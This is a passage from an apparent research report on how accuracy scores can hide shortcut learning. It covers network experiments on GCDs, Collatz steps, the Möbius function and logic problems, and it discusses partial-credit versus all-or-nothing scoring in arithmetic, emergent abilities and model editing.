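A random number up to a million usually has six digits, so the networks hardly ever saw easy pairs such as 6 and 9. Charton therefore drew the training numbers from a log-uniform distribution, which produces one-digit numbers as often as six-digit ones. Both numbers were below 100 in 11% of the new training pairs. The test pairs stayed the same. In base 10, the network got 48 GCDs right, up from 13.

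Large GCDs were still rare in training. In a further experiment, Charton also made the probability of each GCD k up to 100 proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The best networks then got 91 GCDs right, missing only the nine primes from 59 to 97. For some of the bases, the table gives the accuracy on random pairs, followed by the number of GCDs right out of 100.

| Base | Original training pairs | More small numbers | More small numbers and large GCDs |
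|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6%, 7 | 94.4%, 25 | 16.5%, 17 |
| 10 | 84.7%, 13 | 97.6%, 48 | 94.3%, 65 |
| 420 | 96.8%, 38 | 98.1%, 59 | 96.4%, 88 |
| 1000 | 84.7%, 14 | 99.1%, 71 | 97.9%, 91 |

In bases 10, 420 and 1000, the two scores rank the networks in the last two columns in opposite orders. In base 1000, after the second change to the training pairs, the network learned 20 more GCDs but scored 1.2 points lower on random pairs. A developer who chose between the two networks by their score on random pairs would have picked the one that had learned fewer GCDs. The score in base 2 is low because the network never learned to recognise pairs with a GCD of 1, which were too rare in its training data.

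Charton also tried training with all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common. In base 10, a network's score on random pairs was then 81% in round 266, 6% in round 267 and 4% in round 268, while the number of GCDs it got right was 14, 14 and 15. The network was still sorting pairs into the same classes, but the GCDs in each class were now equally common in training, so its answer for each class kept changing. Pairs with a GCD of 1, 3, 7 or 9 all got the answer 1 in round 266 and 73 in round 268. Because 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, changing this one answer could move the score by 61 points.

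A stratified score can mislead too. After 740 rounds of this training, a network using base 1000 got 95 of the 100 GCDs right by Charton's count. But it solved only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, 74% with a GCD of 2 and 85% with a GCD of 3, so it could get at most about 60% of random pairs right. Charton reports both scores, which makes sense because either can be high when the other is low.

### Collatz steps

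A GCD network can score well with only a few different answers, but the task in *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) has millions of possible answers. The task is to compute a "long step" of the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. A long step starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. For example, 7 goes to 11, 17, 26 and then 13, so the answer for 7 is 13.

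A program for this needs two loops. For 7, the first loop runs three times and the second runs once. Both lengths depend on how the starting number ends in binary. For example, the first loop runs once for each 1 at the right-hand end, and 7 is 111 in binary. Among odd numbers, the share with loop lengths k and k′ is

$$P(k, k') = \frac{1}{2^{k+k'}}.$$

Charton and Narayanan trained transformers on random odd numbers up to a trillion, written in every base from 2 to 57. The best networks, in bases 16, 24 and 32, got 99.7% of new numbers right, and the worst, in base 3, got 25%. Many scores fell close to a few values, such as 25%, 37%, 56% and 71%, because the networks learned the numbers with one pair of loop lengths at a time, starting with the most common pair. Numbers with k = k′ = 1 make up 25% of all the numbers. Adding those with k = 2 and k′ = 1 gives 37.5%, and adding the next two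 pairs gives 56.25%.

A network got either nearly all the numbers in a class right or hardly any. The base-11 network was right on 99.9%, 99.9% and 96.6% of the numbers that leave a remainder of 1, 9 and 11, respectively, when divided by 16. It got less than 1% of the other numbers right. Networks that used different bases also failed on mostly the same inputs. The base-15 and base-17 networks, which each scored 81%, were both right or both wrong on 98% of 100,000 numbers.

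Even the networks that scored 99.7% failed on whole classes of numbers. The base-32 network failed on every test number whose binary form ended in ten or more 1s, which is true of one odd number in 512. These numbers accounted for 212 of its 265 errors. After ordinary training, this network failed in much the same way as the previous section's hypothetical adder, which fails only when a carry travels through many columns.

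The wrong answers were also predictable. In odd bases, about 70% of them were the right answer multiplied by exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of 2, because the network had done too few halvings. For example, the base 27 network could do at most three halvings after a single odd step. The sequence goes from 53 to 80, and four halvings then lead to 5. A network that stops after three would answer 10.

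Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks do not rely on shortcuts or shallow statistics, because they have learned real mathematical properties of the problem. Their evidence is good, since a network that was guessing would not be off by exactly the right power of 2. But the 99.7% networks still use a shortcut by this report's definition, because they score well only when long loops are rare. A network may do the arithmetic correctly without having learned when to stop. All-or-nothing scoring counts an answer of 10 instead of 5 as an error, so it doesn't show which part of the method the network has learned and which part is missing.

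More balanced training data, which had helped so much with GCDs, mostly failed here. When Charton and Narayanan made long first loops more common in training, networks using odd bases fell to almost 0%, although one had scored 89% before. Networks using even bases gave mixed results, with a few gains. Networks using odd bases also did badly on an easier version of the task, which required only the two loop lengths. They output "1 and 1" every time and stayed at 25%. Charton and Narayanan suggest that networks have trouble moving away from this common answer because at least one of its two numbers is right 75% of the time.

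Charton and Narayanan trained 108 networks to convert numbers from one base to another, and only eight reached 98% accuracy, all in cases where one base was a multiple of the other. We don't know how the networks in odd bases recognise binary endings, so a full description of a network's answers may not explain how it computes them.

### Squarefree numbers and the Möbius function

A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. The Möbius function is 0 for numbers that are not squarefree. For the rest, it is +1 if they have an even number of prime factors and −1 if they have an odd number. The obvious way to compute it is to factor the number, and no known method is much faster.

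Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, asked how much of this a small transformer could learn. One easy partial rule is to answer "squarefree" unless 4, 9 or 25 divides the number. This is right for about 97% of numbers, but always wrong when the smallest square above 1 that divides the number is 49 or more. Lowry-Duda wanted to see what else a network could find, so he gave it only the remainders of each number on division by the first 100 primes. These remainders determine every number in the experiment, which went up to 10 trillion, but they don't show directly whether a square such as 4 divides it.

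The network predicted whether new numbers were squarefree with 70.64% accuracy, compared with 60.79% for always answering "squarefree". It predicted the Möbius function with 50.98% accuracy, compared with 39.20% for always answering 0.

To find the source of the extra accuracy, Lowry-Duda trained more networks on different inputs. A network given only the remainders on division by 2 and 3 still reached 70.1%. Another, given the remainders for the second hundred primes, did no better than chance, even though those remainders also determine the number. The original network therefore depended on the small primes, and there was no sign that it reconstructed the number from its remainders.

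There is a simple reason why the small primes help. If m is odd and squarefree, then 2m is even and squarefree, and every even squarefree number arises in this way. Up to any large limit, there are therefore about half as many even squarefree numbers as odd ones. It follows that about 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, but only about 41% of even numbers. A program that answers "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right with probability

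$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.811) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.595) \approx 0.703.$$

Using the first 25 primes in the same way raises this only to 70.34%. Lowry-Duda says that talking to other mathematicians about how to compute the function was misleading, because the network only had to predict it.

The network did not learn the sign. When Lowry-Duda trained and tested it only on squarefree numbers, where every answer is +1 or −1, accuracy was about 50%. Its success on the Möbius function had come entirely from spotting numbers that are not squarefree.

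Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proved that several standard learning methods must fail at this. The result for neural networks covers fully connected networks (where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next) of any depth and width. It makes the following assumptions:

- The input consists of a number's remainders for many different primes, or of its digits in one prime base, with each remainder or digit represented as a point on a circle.
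- The weights start at random, and training follows a noisy version of gradient descent, the usual method of small adjustments.
- The number of training steps and the precision of each step grow no faster than some fixed power of d, the number of remainders or digits.

For large enough d, the trained network then has a vanishingly small chance of beating the constant answer 0 by more than a tiny margin. The margin is measured in squared error, so the theorem still allows a network to recognise squarefree numbers. For those numbers the answer is +1 or −1, and a network that can't predict the sign better than chance minimises its expected squared error by answering 0.

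The proof relies on a symmetry. Rotating the circles that represent the input does not change how well these methods learn, so a method that could learn the Möbius function could also learn every rotated version of it. The Möbius function has almost no correlation with any of the simple wave patterns on these inputs, so its rotated versions differ too much from one another for one method to learn them all with limited training. Pozdnyakov proves similar bounds for two other families of methods if they have the same symmetry.

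Lowry-Duda's transformer doesn't meet these conditions, because it learned its own representation of the input and trained on small random batches. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the transformer's failure, though Pozdnyakov expects that such networks can't learn the function either. The bounds also apply only when d is large enough, and the theorem gives no figure for 13-digit numbers.

Pozdnyakov notes that the bounds would be stronger under the generalized Riemann hypothesis. For inputs made of remainders, the known limit on the correlation shrinks faster than any power of 1/log X, where X is the size of the range of numbers. Under the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, it would shrink roughly as fast as X^(−1/4). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude,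 proved both the Riemann hypothesis and this generalized version in November 2026. If the proof is correct, the stronger bounds no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

### Logic problems from different sources

The skewed scores so far came from the properties of numbers. In logic, the experimenter also has to decide what counts as a random problem. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied problems about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. For example, "Alice is smart" and "If smart, evil" imply that Alice is evil. Each problem used 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and needed at most six steps of reasoning.

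Before training BERT, a language model from 2018, the researchers checked that it was large enough for the task. They set its connections by hand so that each layer carried out one step of reasoning, and this version solved every problem of up to ten steps. This showed that the network could hold a correct solution, and they then tested whether training would find one.

Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. In the first, they picked facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements follow. In the second, they chose at random which statements are true and then picked facts and rules that agree with those choices. Both methods can produce every problem in the collection. Drawing evenly from all possible problems would have been a poor test, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent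 by the number of reasoning steps.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

After training on a mixture of both kinds of problem, the model was at least 95.6% accurate on new problems from the mixture. Zhang and colleagues then changed the answers-first method slightly, so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs. Accuracy on the six-step problems made this way was 55.2%.

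They conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, since the correct method would work however the problems were chosen. This seems right for the network trained on answers-first problems, because its accuracy fell to 66.9% even on rules-first problems that need a single step. It is less clear for the other network, which stayed above 99% on answers-first problems of up to two steps and got 96.0% at three. That network may have learned something close to the right method for short problems and relied on other patterns for long ones.

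One such pattern is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements follow but never fewer, so problems with many rules are more likely to have the answer "true". Among rules-first problems, 49.9% of the answers were "true" when there were 38 rules, and 92.7% when there were 80. Zhang and colleagues call such patterns statistical features, and argue that this one comes from logic itself and would appear in almost any collection of problems.

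To test whether BERT used the number of rules to guess the answer, the researchers discarded problems until "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. The network trained on the original rules-first problems was less accurate on this balanced set, falling from 95.5% to 88.3% on problems that needed six steps. A network trained on balanced problems scored 94.4% on the same test. Balanced training also raised accuracy on answers-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the errors on those problems remained.

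Removing several patterns at once quickly becomes expensive. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", where p is more than half, then keeping the original number of such problems with balanced answers means generating at least

$$\frac{0.5}{1-p}$$

times as many. Among rules-first problems with exactly 15 facts, p is 90.8%, so this takes about 5.5 times as many problems. If the rules also have a certain average length, p rises to 97.5% and the factor to 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, p is 99.1% and the factor is 55.6. Patterns can combine in countless ways, and some may be too complicated for anyone to describe. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to find and remove them all.

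The argument is strong against generating random problems and discarding some, but it doesn't prove that every method must fail. For example, an experimenter could take a problem whose answer is "true" and replace one essential rule so that the answer becomes "false", keeping the number of facts and rules the same. Such pairs could contain new patterns, as planted solutions do in 3-SAT, so the experimenter would still have to test the network on problems from another source.

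### Shortcuts that are exact up to a limit

Some researchers use "shortcut" for a method that takes fewer steps than the usual one, even if it always gives the right answer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) do so in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. One with three states can find the remainder when a number is divided by 3. It reads the digits of 4,217 from left to right and finds the remainders of 4, 42, 421 and 4,217 in turn, which are 1, 0, 1 and 2.

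This takes as many steps as there are digits, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and no loop. A shorter method adds all the digits at once. Here they sum to 14, which also leaves a remainder of 2. Liu and colleagues proved that some shorter method exists for every finite automaton. Each symbol acts as a table that gives the next state for every current state. Two neighbouring tables combine into one, so combining them in pairs reduces 1,024 symbols to a single table in ten rounds. In general, a transformer whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length can reproduce the automaton exactly on all inputs of that length. For many automata, a constant number of layers is enough.

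In their experiments, ordinary training found solutions of this kind that did very well on same-distribution tests, but accuracy could fall on longer inputs or on inputs with a different mix of symbols. An exact solution is not a shortcut in this report's sense if the intended rule only covers inputs up to the length the solution was built for, because it gets every such input right. If the rule covers inputs of any length, the same solution may be a shortcut.

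The automata also show why the base matters so much for GCDs. In base 10, an automaton can determine whether a number is even from the last digit alone, but it needs every digit to find the remainder on division by 3.

### From small models to frontier models

These experiments show that ordinary training on random examples can produce a network that scores 97% or more on a test from the same distribution but fails on whole classes of inputs. The evidence is unusually clear because the experimenters controlled the training data, could compute every right answer, and could retrain a network with one thing changed, such as the base, the choice of primes or the way of picking problems. One such network is enough to show that a high score on a random test doesn't guarantee that a model of any size has learned the intended rule.

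The same experiments provide little evidence about what larger models can do. Charton's networks had to give a GCD without writing out any steps, after training only on pairs of numbers and their GCDs. A frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) can write out the steps of Euclid's algorithm or run a program that does them. It can also run a program to find the prime factors of a 13-digit number, then use them to work out the sign of the Möbius function. Charton's finding that size made no difference comes from networks of up to 714 million adjustable numbers, on one task with one kind of training, so it doesn't support predictions about much larger models trained on text and code.

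Alpöge's proof with Claude shows how far models have moved beyond such tasks. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and that two independent groups confirmed it within a day. But people can trust the proof because every step was checked, so it isn't evidence that Claude follows the intended rule on tasks where people check only a sample of its answers.

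There is little direct evidence on how often frontier models have gaps like those of the GCD networks. In base 10, the distribution of GCDs and the 13 values the network had learned are enough to predict a score of 84.3%, close to the measured 84.7%. Outsiders rarely know a frontier model's training data in that much detail, so they usually have to look for gaps by changing the questions and seeing which answers change.

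## What partial-credit scores show and hide

Long multiplication is useful for studying partial credit because a tester can mark each digit of the answer separately. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's models on it between January and May 2023. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, GPT-4 was right 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%, but both scores fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew longer. Many of the wrong answers were still partly right, with the correct first or last digits, length, or number of zeros at the end.

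### Digits that need little work

Dziri and colleagues predicted which digits a model would get right from a quantity called relative information gain. It measures how much of the uncertainty about one digit of the answer, Y, disappears for someone who sees certain digits of the question, X:

$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is the sum of −P(y) log₂ P(y) over the possible digits y, in bits, and H(Y | X) is the average entropy of Y left after seeing X. The gain is 0 if X doesn't help predict Y, and 1 if X determines Y.

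The last digit of a product has an entropy of 3.034 bits, less than the 3.322 bits of an evenly random digit, because 27% of products end in 0 and only 4% end in 1. Knowing the last digit of one factor lowers the entropy to 2.358 bits, averaged over all ten digits. If that digit is 3, the product can still end in any digit with equal probability, so 3.322 bits remain. If it is 5, the product ends in 0 or 5, which leaves one bit, and if it is 0, the product ends in 0, so no bits remain. The gain is the fraction of entropy removed, which is (3.034 − 2.358)/3.034, or 0.223. Knowing both last digits gives a gain of 1.000 because together they determine the last digit of the product. For example, a number ending in 3 times a number ending in 7 always ends in 1. The table gives the gains for products of two four-digit numbers.

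| Digit of the product | Digits seen | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | Last digit of one factor | 0.223 |
| Last | Last digits of both | 1.000 |
| Second to last | Last digits of both | 0.101 |
| First | First digit of one factor | 0.199 |
| First | First digits of both | 0.793 |
| Second | First digits of both | 0.088 |

The list of gains above 0.01 has no entry for the four middle digits. Dziri and colleagues call the patterns on the list surface patterns, and argue that a model which relies on them gives a false impression of working through the steps. This description fits the first digit, which a model can estimate from the rough size of the factors. It fits the last digit less well, because long multiplication also finds that digit from the last digits of the two factors. Both a shortcut and the intended rule would therefore produce a correct last digit.

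The product of 8,331 and 5,015 is 41,779,965. Because the factors end in 1 and 5, the product must end in 5. Because they are four-digit numbers starting with 8 and 5, it must be between 40 million and 54 million, so its first digit is 4 or 5. A system that always gets the first and last digits of an eight-digit product right and guesses the other six at random will get 2 + 6 × 0.1 = 2.6 digits right on average. It will score 32.5% with partial credit but get the whole product right only about once in a million tries.

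Even a much higher digit score may not guarantee that any answers are fully correct. If a fraction p of the digits in L-digit answers are right, at most L(1 − p) of the answers contain an error, so the share of fully correct answers is at least 1 − L(1 − p). It is also at most p. For eight-digit answers and a digit score of 81%, the lower limit is below zero, so the all-or-nothing score could be anything from 0% to 81%. The digit score would have to be above 87.5% to guarantee that some answers are fully correct.

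In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) report on a network close to the bottom of that range. They trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with no intermediate steps written out. It got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer network did no better.

The errors were in the middle of the product. Counting digits from the right, starting at 0, digit k of the product of a and b is

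$$c_k = \Big(\sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}\Big) \bmod 10,$$

where r is the carry from the column to the right. Digit 0 depends on one product of two digits. Digit 3 depends on ten, four in its own column and six that feed the carry. The network soon learned digits 0, 1 and 7, and later digit 2, but it never mastered digits 3 to 6. If the four digits it learned were always right, the other four must have been right about 62% of the time on average to give a score of 81%.

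Bai and colleagues conclude that training of this kind doesn't lead transformers to combine information from distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication doesn't inherently require combining distant digits, because each step of the school method involves only two digits and a carry. A network with 321 parameters, built to apply one local rule repeatedly, learned multiplication and got every answer right on numbers up to 683 times longer than those in training. The difficulty therefore depends on how a network lays out the calculation, and the 81% score can't be a limit set by the task.

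### Multiplication by newer models

The scores from 2023 are out of date. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reported that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any reasoning, though frontier models still could not solve five-digit ones this way. Written reasoning makes a large difference. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5, since superseded, got the first 15 significant digits right on 97.8% of multiplications with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Commercial models also often use a calculator or a program to multiply large numbers.

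*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) examines the many errors that small models still make without tools. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, got 56.4% of 16,991 products right. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, so a score based on closeness in size would rate them as nearly perfect. When the tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly even or odd 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a random wrong digit. Digit-by-digit marking gives no credit for an answer that is close in size or for a wrong digit that is correctly even or odd.

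Neither kind is a reliable guide to accuracy. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right (60.8%), but when it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was correctly even or odd only 69.5% of the time. In the Llama and Gemma models that Bolton and colleagues tested, the rate was close to chance.

### Sudden abilities and smooth scores

The choice between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring is central to a dispute about how language models improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. One of its examples is a set of short sums and products. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on it, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored much higher. If abilities appear this way, developers can't predict what a larger model will do by extending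 the trend from smaller ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has L tokens (the units of text that a model writes one at a time), and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The expected share of correct tokens is p, and the whole answer is right with probability

$$p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^L.$$

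For an eight-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the share of fully correct answers from 0.4% to 17%, and raising p to 0.95 brings it to 66%. Steady improvement in p can look like a long period of failure followed by a rapid rise. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must change to turn the model's answer into the right one, and that the improvement then looked smooth and predictable.

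Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On three tasks, they applied several measures that give partial credit for text resembling the right answer, and the jumps remained. This is weak evidence about arithmetic, because two of the measures, BLEU and ROUGE, match whole words and would give no credit for a number with seven of its eight digits right. Jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which is better evidence because those tasks have no long answer to get partly right.

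But they also found that on six tasks where small models scored close to chance, cross-entropy loss was already improving with size. For a single question, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. A model that samples its answer from its own probabilities is therefore right with probability exp(−loss). When the loss falls from 8 to 4, the chance of a right answer rises only from 0.03% to 1.8%, which an ordinary test would hardly detect. A further fall to 1 raises it to 37%.

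Multiple-choice accuracy has a built-in threshold because it depends only on which option the model rates highest. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore replaced it with two continuous measures, including the probability of the correct option. On two large collections of exam questions, both measures still improved suddenly once the model's loss on its general training text fell below a certain level, so scoring can't explain every jump.

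Edit distance can also mislead, because it ignores the size of a numerical error. If the correct sum is 5,582, the answers 5,583 and 9,582 are each one digit away, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 4,000. The 2025 survey raises doubts about whether the measure suits arithmetic at all. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested it on a word-unscrambling task. As models grew, their edit distance improved steadily and then levelled off, while the share of fully correct words jumped. The two measures were only weakly related.

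Wu and Lo suggest another reason why a score can stay flat before it jumps. They sorted multiple-choice questions by difficulty and tested 56 models. Below the size at which overall accuracy rose sharply, larger models at first did better on the easy questions and worse on the hard ones, and the two trends roughly cancelled out. One hard question asks where the second law of thermodynamics says heat "doesn't" flow without external energy. Small models gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the negation, and 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". Some of the change hidden by the flat score was therefore movement towards a shortcut, and a smoother score would not necessarily show progress towards the intended rule.

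Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a jump in all-or-nothing accuracy doesn't prove a sudden change in the model. The jump still matters to someone who needs the whole answer, since a multiplication result with one wrong digit is useless on an invoice. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, not only about the score's mathematical form.

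### When tokens are not independent

The formula p^L is often a poor approximation of the probability that a whole answer is correct. When a model samples its answer to a given question, the exact probability is p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L, where each factor is the chance of getting that token right after getting all the earlier ones right. Using p^L instead assumes that this chance is the same at every position and on every question, and that a tester can measure it without checking whether the earlier tokens were right.

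Bai and colleagues' network violates the first assumption, because it got some digits right nearly always and others often wrong. Uneven chances have a smaller product than equal chances with the same average, so the formula overestimates the share of whole answers that are right. For the network's digit score of 81%, the formula predicts 19%, but only about 1% of whole answers were right.

Differences between questions have the opposite effect. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and only half the tokens right on the rest. Its token score is 75%. For eight-token answers, the formula predicts that 10% will be entirely right, but the true figure is just over 50%. Likewise, the GCD networks in the previous section were right on nearly all pairs with certain GCDs and wrong on nearly all the others.

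Dziri and colleagues used the same mathematics to argue that language models would fail at long calculations. If each of n steps fails independently with probability ε, all of them succeed with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is also the chance that a rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of questions passes n random ones. If ε is 1%, the chance of getting 1,000 steps right is about 0.004%. Dziri and colleagues consider longer problems for a fixed model, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues consider better models with a fixed number of steps.

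The conclusion follows only if mistakes are independent and a model rarely recovers from them. Dziri and colleagues' own data cast doubt on this. When GPT models correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, 82.3% of the answers had at least one error in the written steps. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign of memorised answers, which is plausible. It also means that an all-or-nothing score for the final answer can give full marks for faulty working. GPT-5's 97.8% shows that language models don't inevitably fail at long calculations.

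### Progress that the answers don't reveal

For some problems, no way of scoring the answers would show that a network is making progress. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained on sparse parity, where the answer is the parity of a few bits hidden among many irrelevant ones. With three relevant bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible sets. Because any two different parity rules disagree on half of all inputs, a rule with two right bits and one wrong one scores 50%, the same as a rule with no right bits.

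Most of the networks stayed near 50% accuracy for a long time and then quickly reached 100%. For one idealised network, Barak and colleagues proved that the error rate stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the training time. The network doesn't seem to be trying sets at random until it hits the right one, although its scores make it look that way. A random search would sometimes succeed at once, but in a million training runs none succeeded near the start. Training time also depended much more on a network's starting connections than on which random examples it saw.

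In their explanation, the relevant bits have a slightly larger average effect on each adjustment, so training gradually strengthens the connections to those bits. Accuracy rises only when the connections are strong enough. Cross-entropy loss stays flat here too, although it showed the early improvement in Wei and colleagues' small models. Researchers have to measure the connections directly to see the progress.

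Changing how a model chooses its answers can sometimes reveal an ability that its score hides. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models were trained on multiplication using a mixture of examples with and without written steps. When only a tenth of the examples had steps, accuracy stayed near 0% if the models always chose the most likely next token, but in some runs it jumped to about 10% when they sampled tokens from their predicted probabilities. The models got the product right when they wrote out the steps, but they wrote them out only as often as the training examples did. Further training that rewarded correct answers then brought accuracy to 100%.

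### Credit for finishing a correct answer

Partial credit can be badly misleading when the test supplies part of the answer. Model editing means changing a particular fact in a trained language model without retraining it. Researchers usually judged an edit by the share of tokens that matched the new answer. They used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts each next one. Suppose the new answer is "Horacio Coppola". A model that would have named someone else can still earn credit for "Coppola" after the tester supplies "Horacio".

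Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this procedure with ordinary question answering on three language models, using questions the models had got wrong before editing. GRACE, a method that stores edits in an added memory, scored between 0.983 and 0.999 under the usual procedure, but between 0.012 and 0.018 when the models had to answer normally.

The two procedures differed in several ways, so the researchers also changed these one at a time on a sample of 3,000 questions. The table shows the results for GRACE and another method, ROME, which alters the connections thought to hold the old fact. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

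| Test procedure | GRACE | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure, with token matching and teacher forcing | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| Add instructions to the question | 0.412 | 0.930 |
| Stop supplying correct tokens | 0.036 | 0.851 |
| Have another language model judge the whole answer | 0.003 | 0.783 |
| Let the edited model decide when to stop | 0.000 | 0.556 |

Most of the drop in GRACE's score came from adding instructions, so its edits worked mainly for the exact wording used in editing. Teacher forcing then accounted for nearly all the remaining credit. Judging the whole answer instead of matching tokens had a smaller effect on both methods.

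The size of each effect depends on the order of the changes. With the original wording, GRACE scored 0.992 when it wrote its own tokens and the judge assessed the whole answer, but its score fell to 0.301 when it also determined where its answer ended. Some edited models gave the right name and then kept repeating it or added something false. A user might forgive the repetition, so the lowest scores don't always mean that an edit failed. But a token-match score near 1 did not show that the model would answer correctly in normal use.

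### Telling a step from a shortcut

A part of an answer that looks like a shortcut may be a step the network needs. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, January 2026) tracked small transformers as they learned to add four numbers of up to three digits. People start with the units and carry to the left, but the networks learned the thousands digit of the sum first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the units first. Networks trained to multiply a long number by a single digit learned the digits of the answer from both ends towards the middle.

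Zhao and colleagues explain the order by looking at which digits of the question predict which digits of the answer. The first digit of each number helps to predict the thousands digit of the sum. The units digit of one number doesn't help to predict the sum's units digit, because the other three units digits could be anything. It does help once a network has worked out the carry from the units column. If the carry is 3, the four units digits add up to between 30 and 36, so if one of them is 3, the others must all be 9 and the sum ends in 0.

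To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. Accuracy on the lower digits then stayed close to chance. The same happened when the answers were correct but training ignored errors in the thousands digit. So for addition problems, credit for the first digit did measure progress, although the networks' method was very different from the one taught in school.

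In multiplication, a network that fails can earn the same early credit as one that succeeds. Bai and colleagues trained a second network of the same size that also had to predict the running total in each column, and it reached 99% accuracy on whole products. Both networks learned digits 0, 1 and 7 first, so a digit score at that stage could not have shown which of them would succeed. The difference appeared only when the second network went on to learn the middle digits.

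All-or-nothing scoring can miss skills that a model has learned. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a small network wrote out its multiplications and got 0.0% of the final answers right. Its written steps showed that it could multiply single digits and append the right number of zeros, but it usually failed when it had to sum as many as nine numbers at once. Credit for those steps would show what the network had learned and where its method broke down, but it would still be unable to complete the full multiplications.

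Partial credit therefore measures progress towards the intended rule when it rewards a step that the system needs for the whole answer and can't easily get right in another way. A tester can check the second condition by calculating what a shortcut would score. Bolton and colleagues did this for even and odd digits. When Qwen3.5-2B got the units digit wrong, it was still correctly even or odd 89.8% of the time, but three-quarters of all products are even, and the model's tendency to write even digits would give 79.1% by itself. For tens, the model scored 92.7%, and the same calculation gives about 44%, so only the tens result is strong evidence that the model keeps track of more than common endings.

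Scoring each part separately also helps, because an average of 81% does not show that the missing digits are always in the middle. If some parts stop improving while whole answers remain wrong, the credit probably comes from a shortcut or a partial method that will not develop into the full one. This matters more when the score is also the training reward, because training then reinforces whatever earned the credit. An example is rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes.

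## Benchmarks that can be answered without the question

An outsider who knows little about a model's training data can still check whether a benchmark requires the intended rule. The tester deletes something that the rule needs, such as the question or the image, and measures how much accuracy remains. The result is a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the method into four steps:

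1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training example and every test question down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
4. Test it on the shortened test questions.

The tester then compares the score with the score expected from guessing. If there are k equally common answers, guessing earns 1/k. If one answer is more common than the rest, the tester instead uses the score of a program that always gives that answer.

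Audits of large language models usually skip the third step and give the shortened questions to a model that has already finished training. A useful measure is then the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps,

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{short}} - c}{s_{\text{full}} - c},$$

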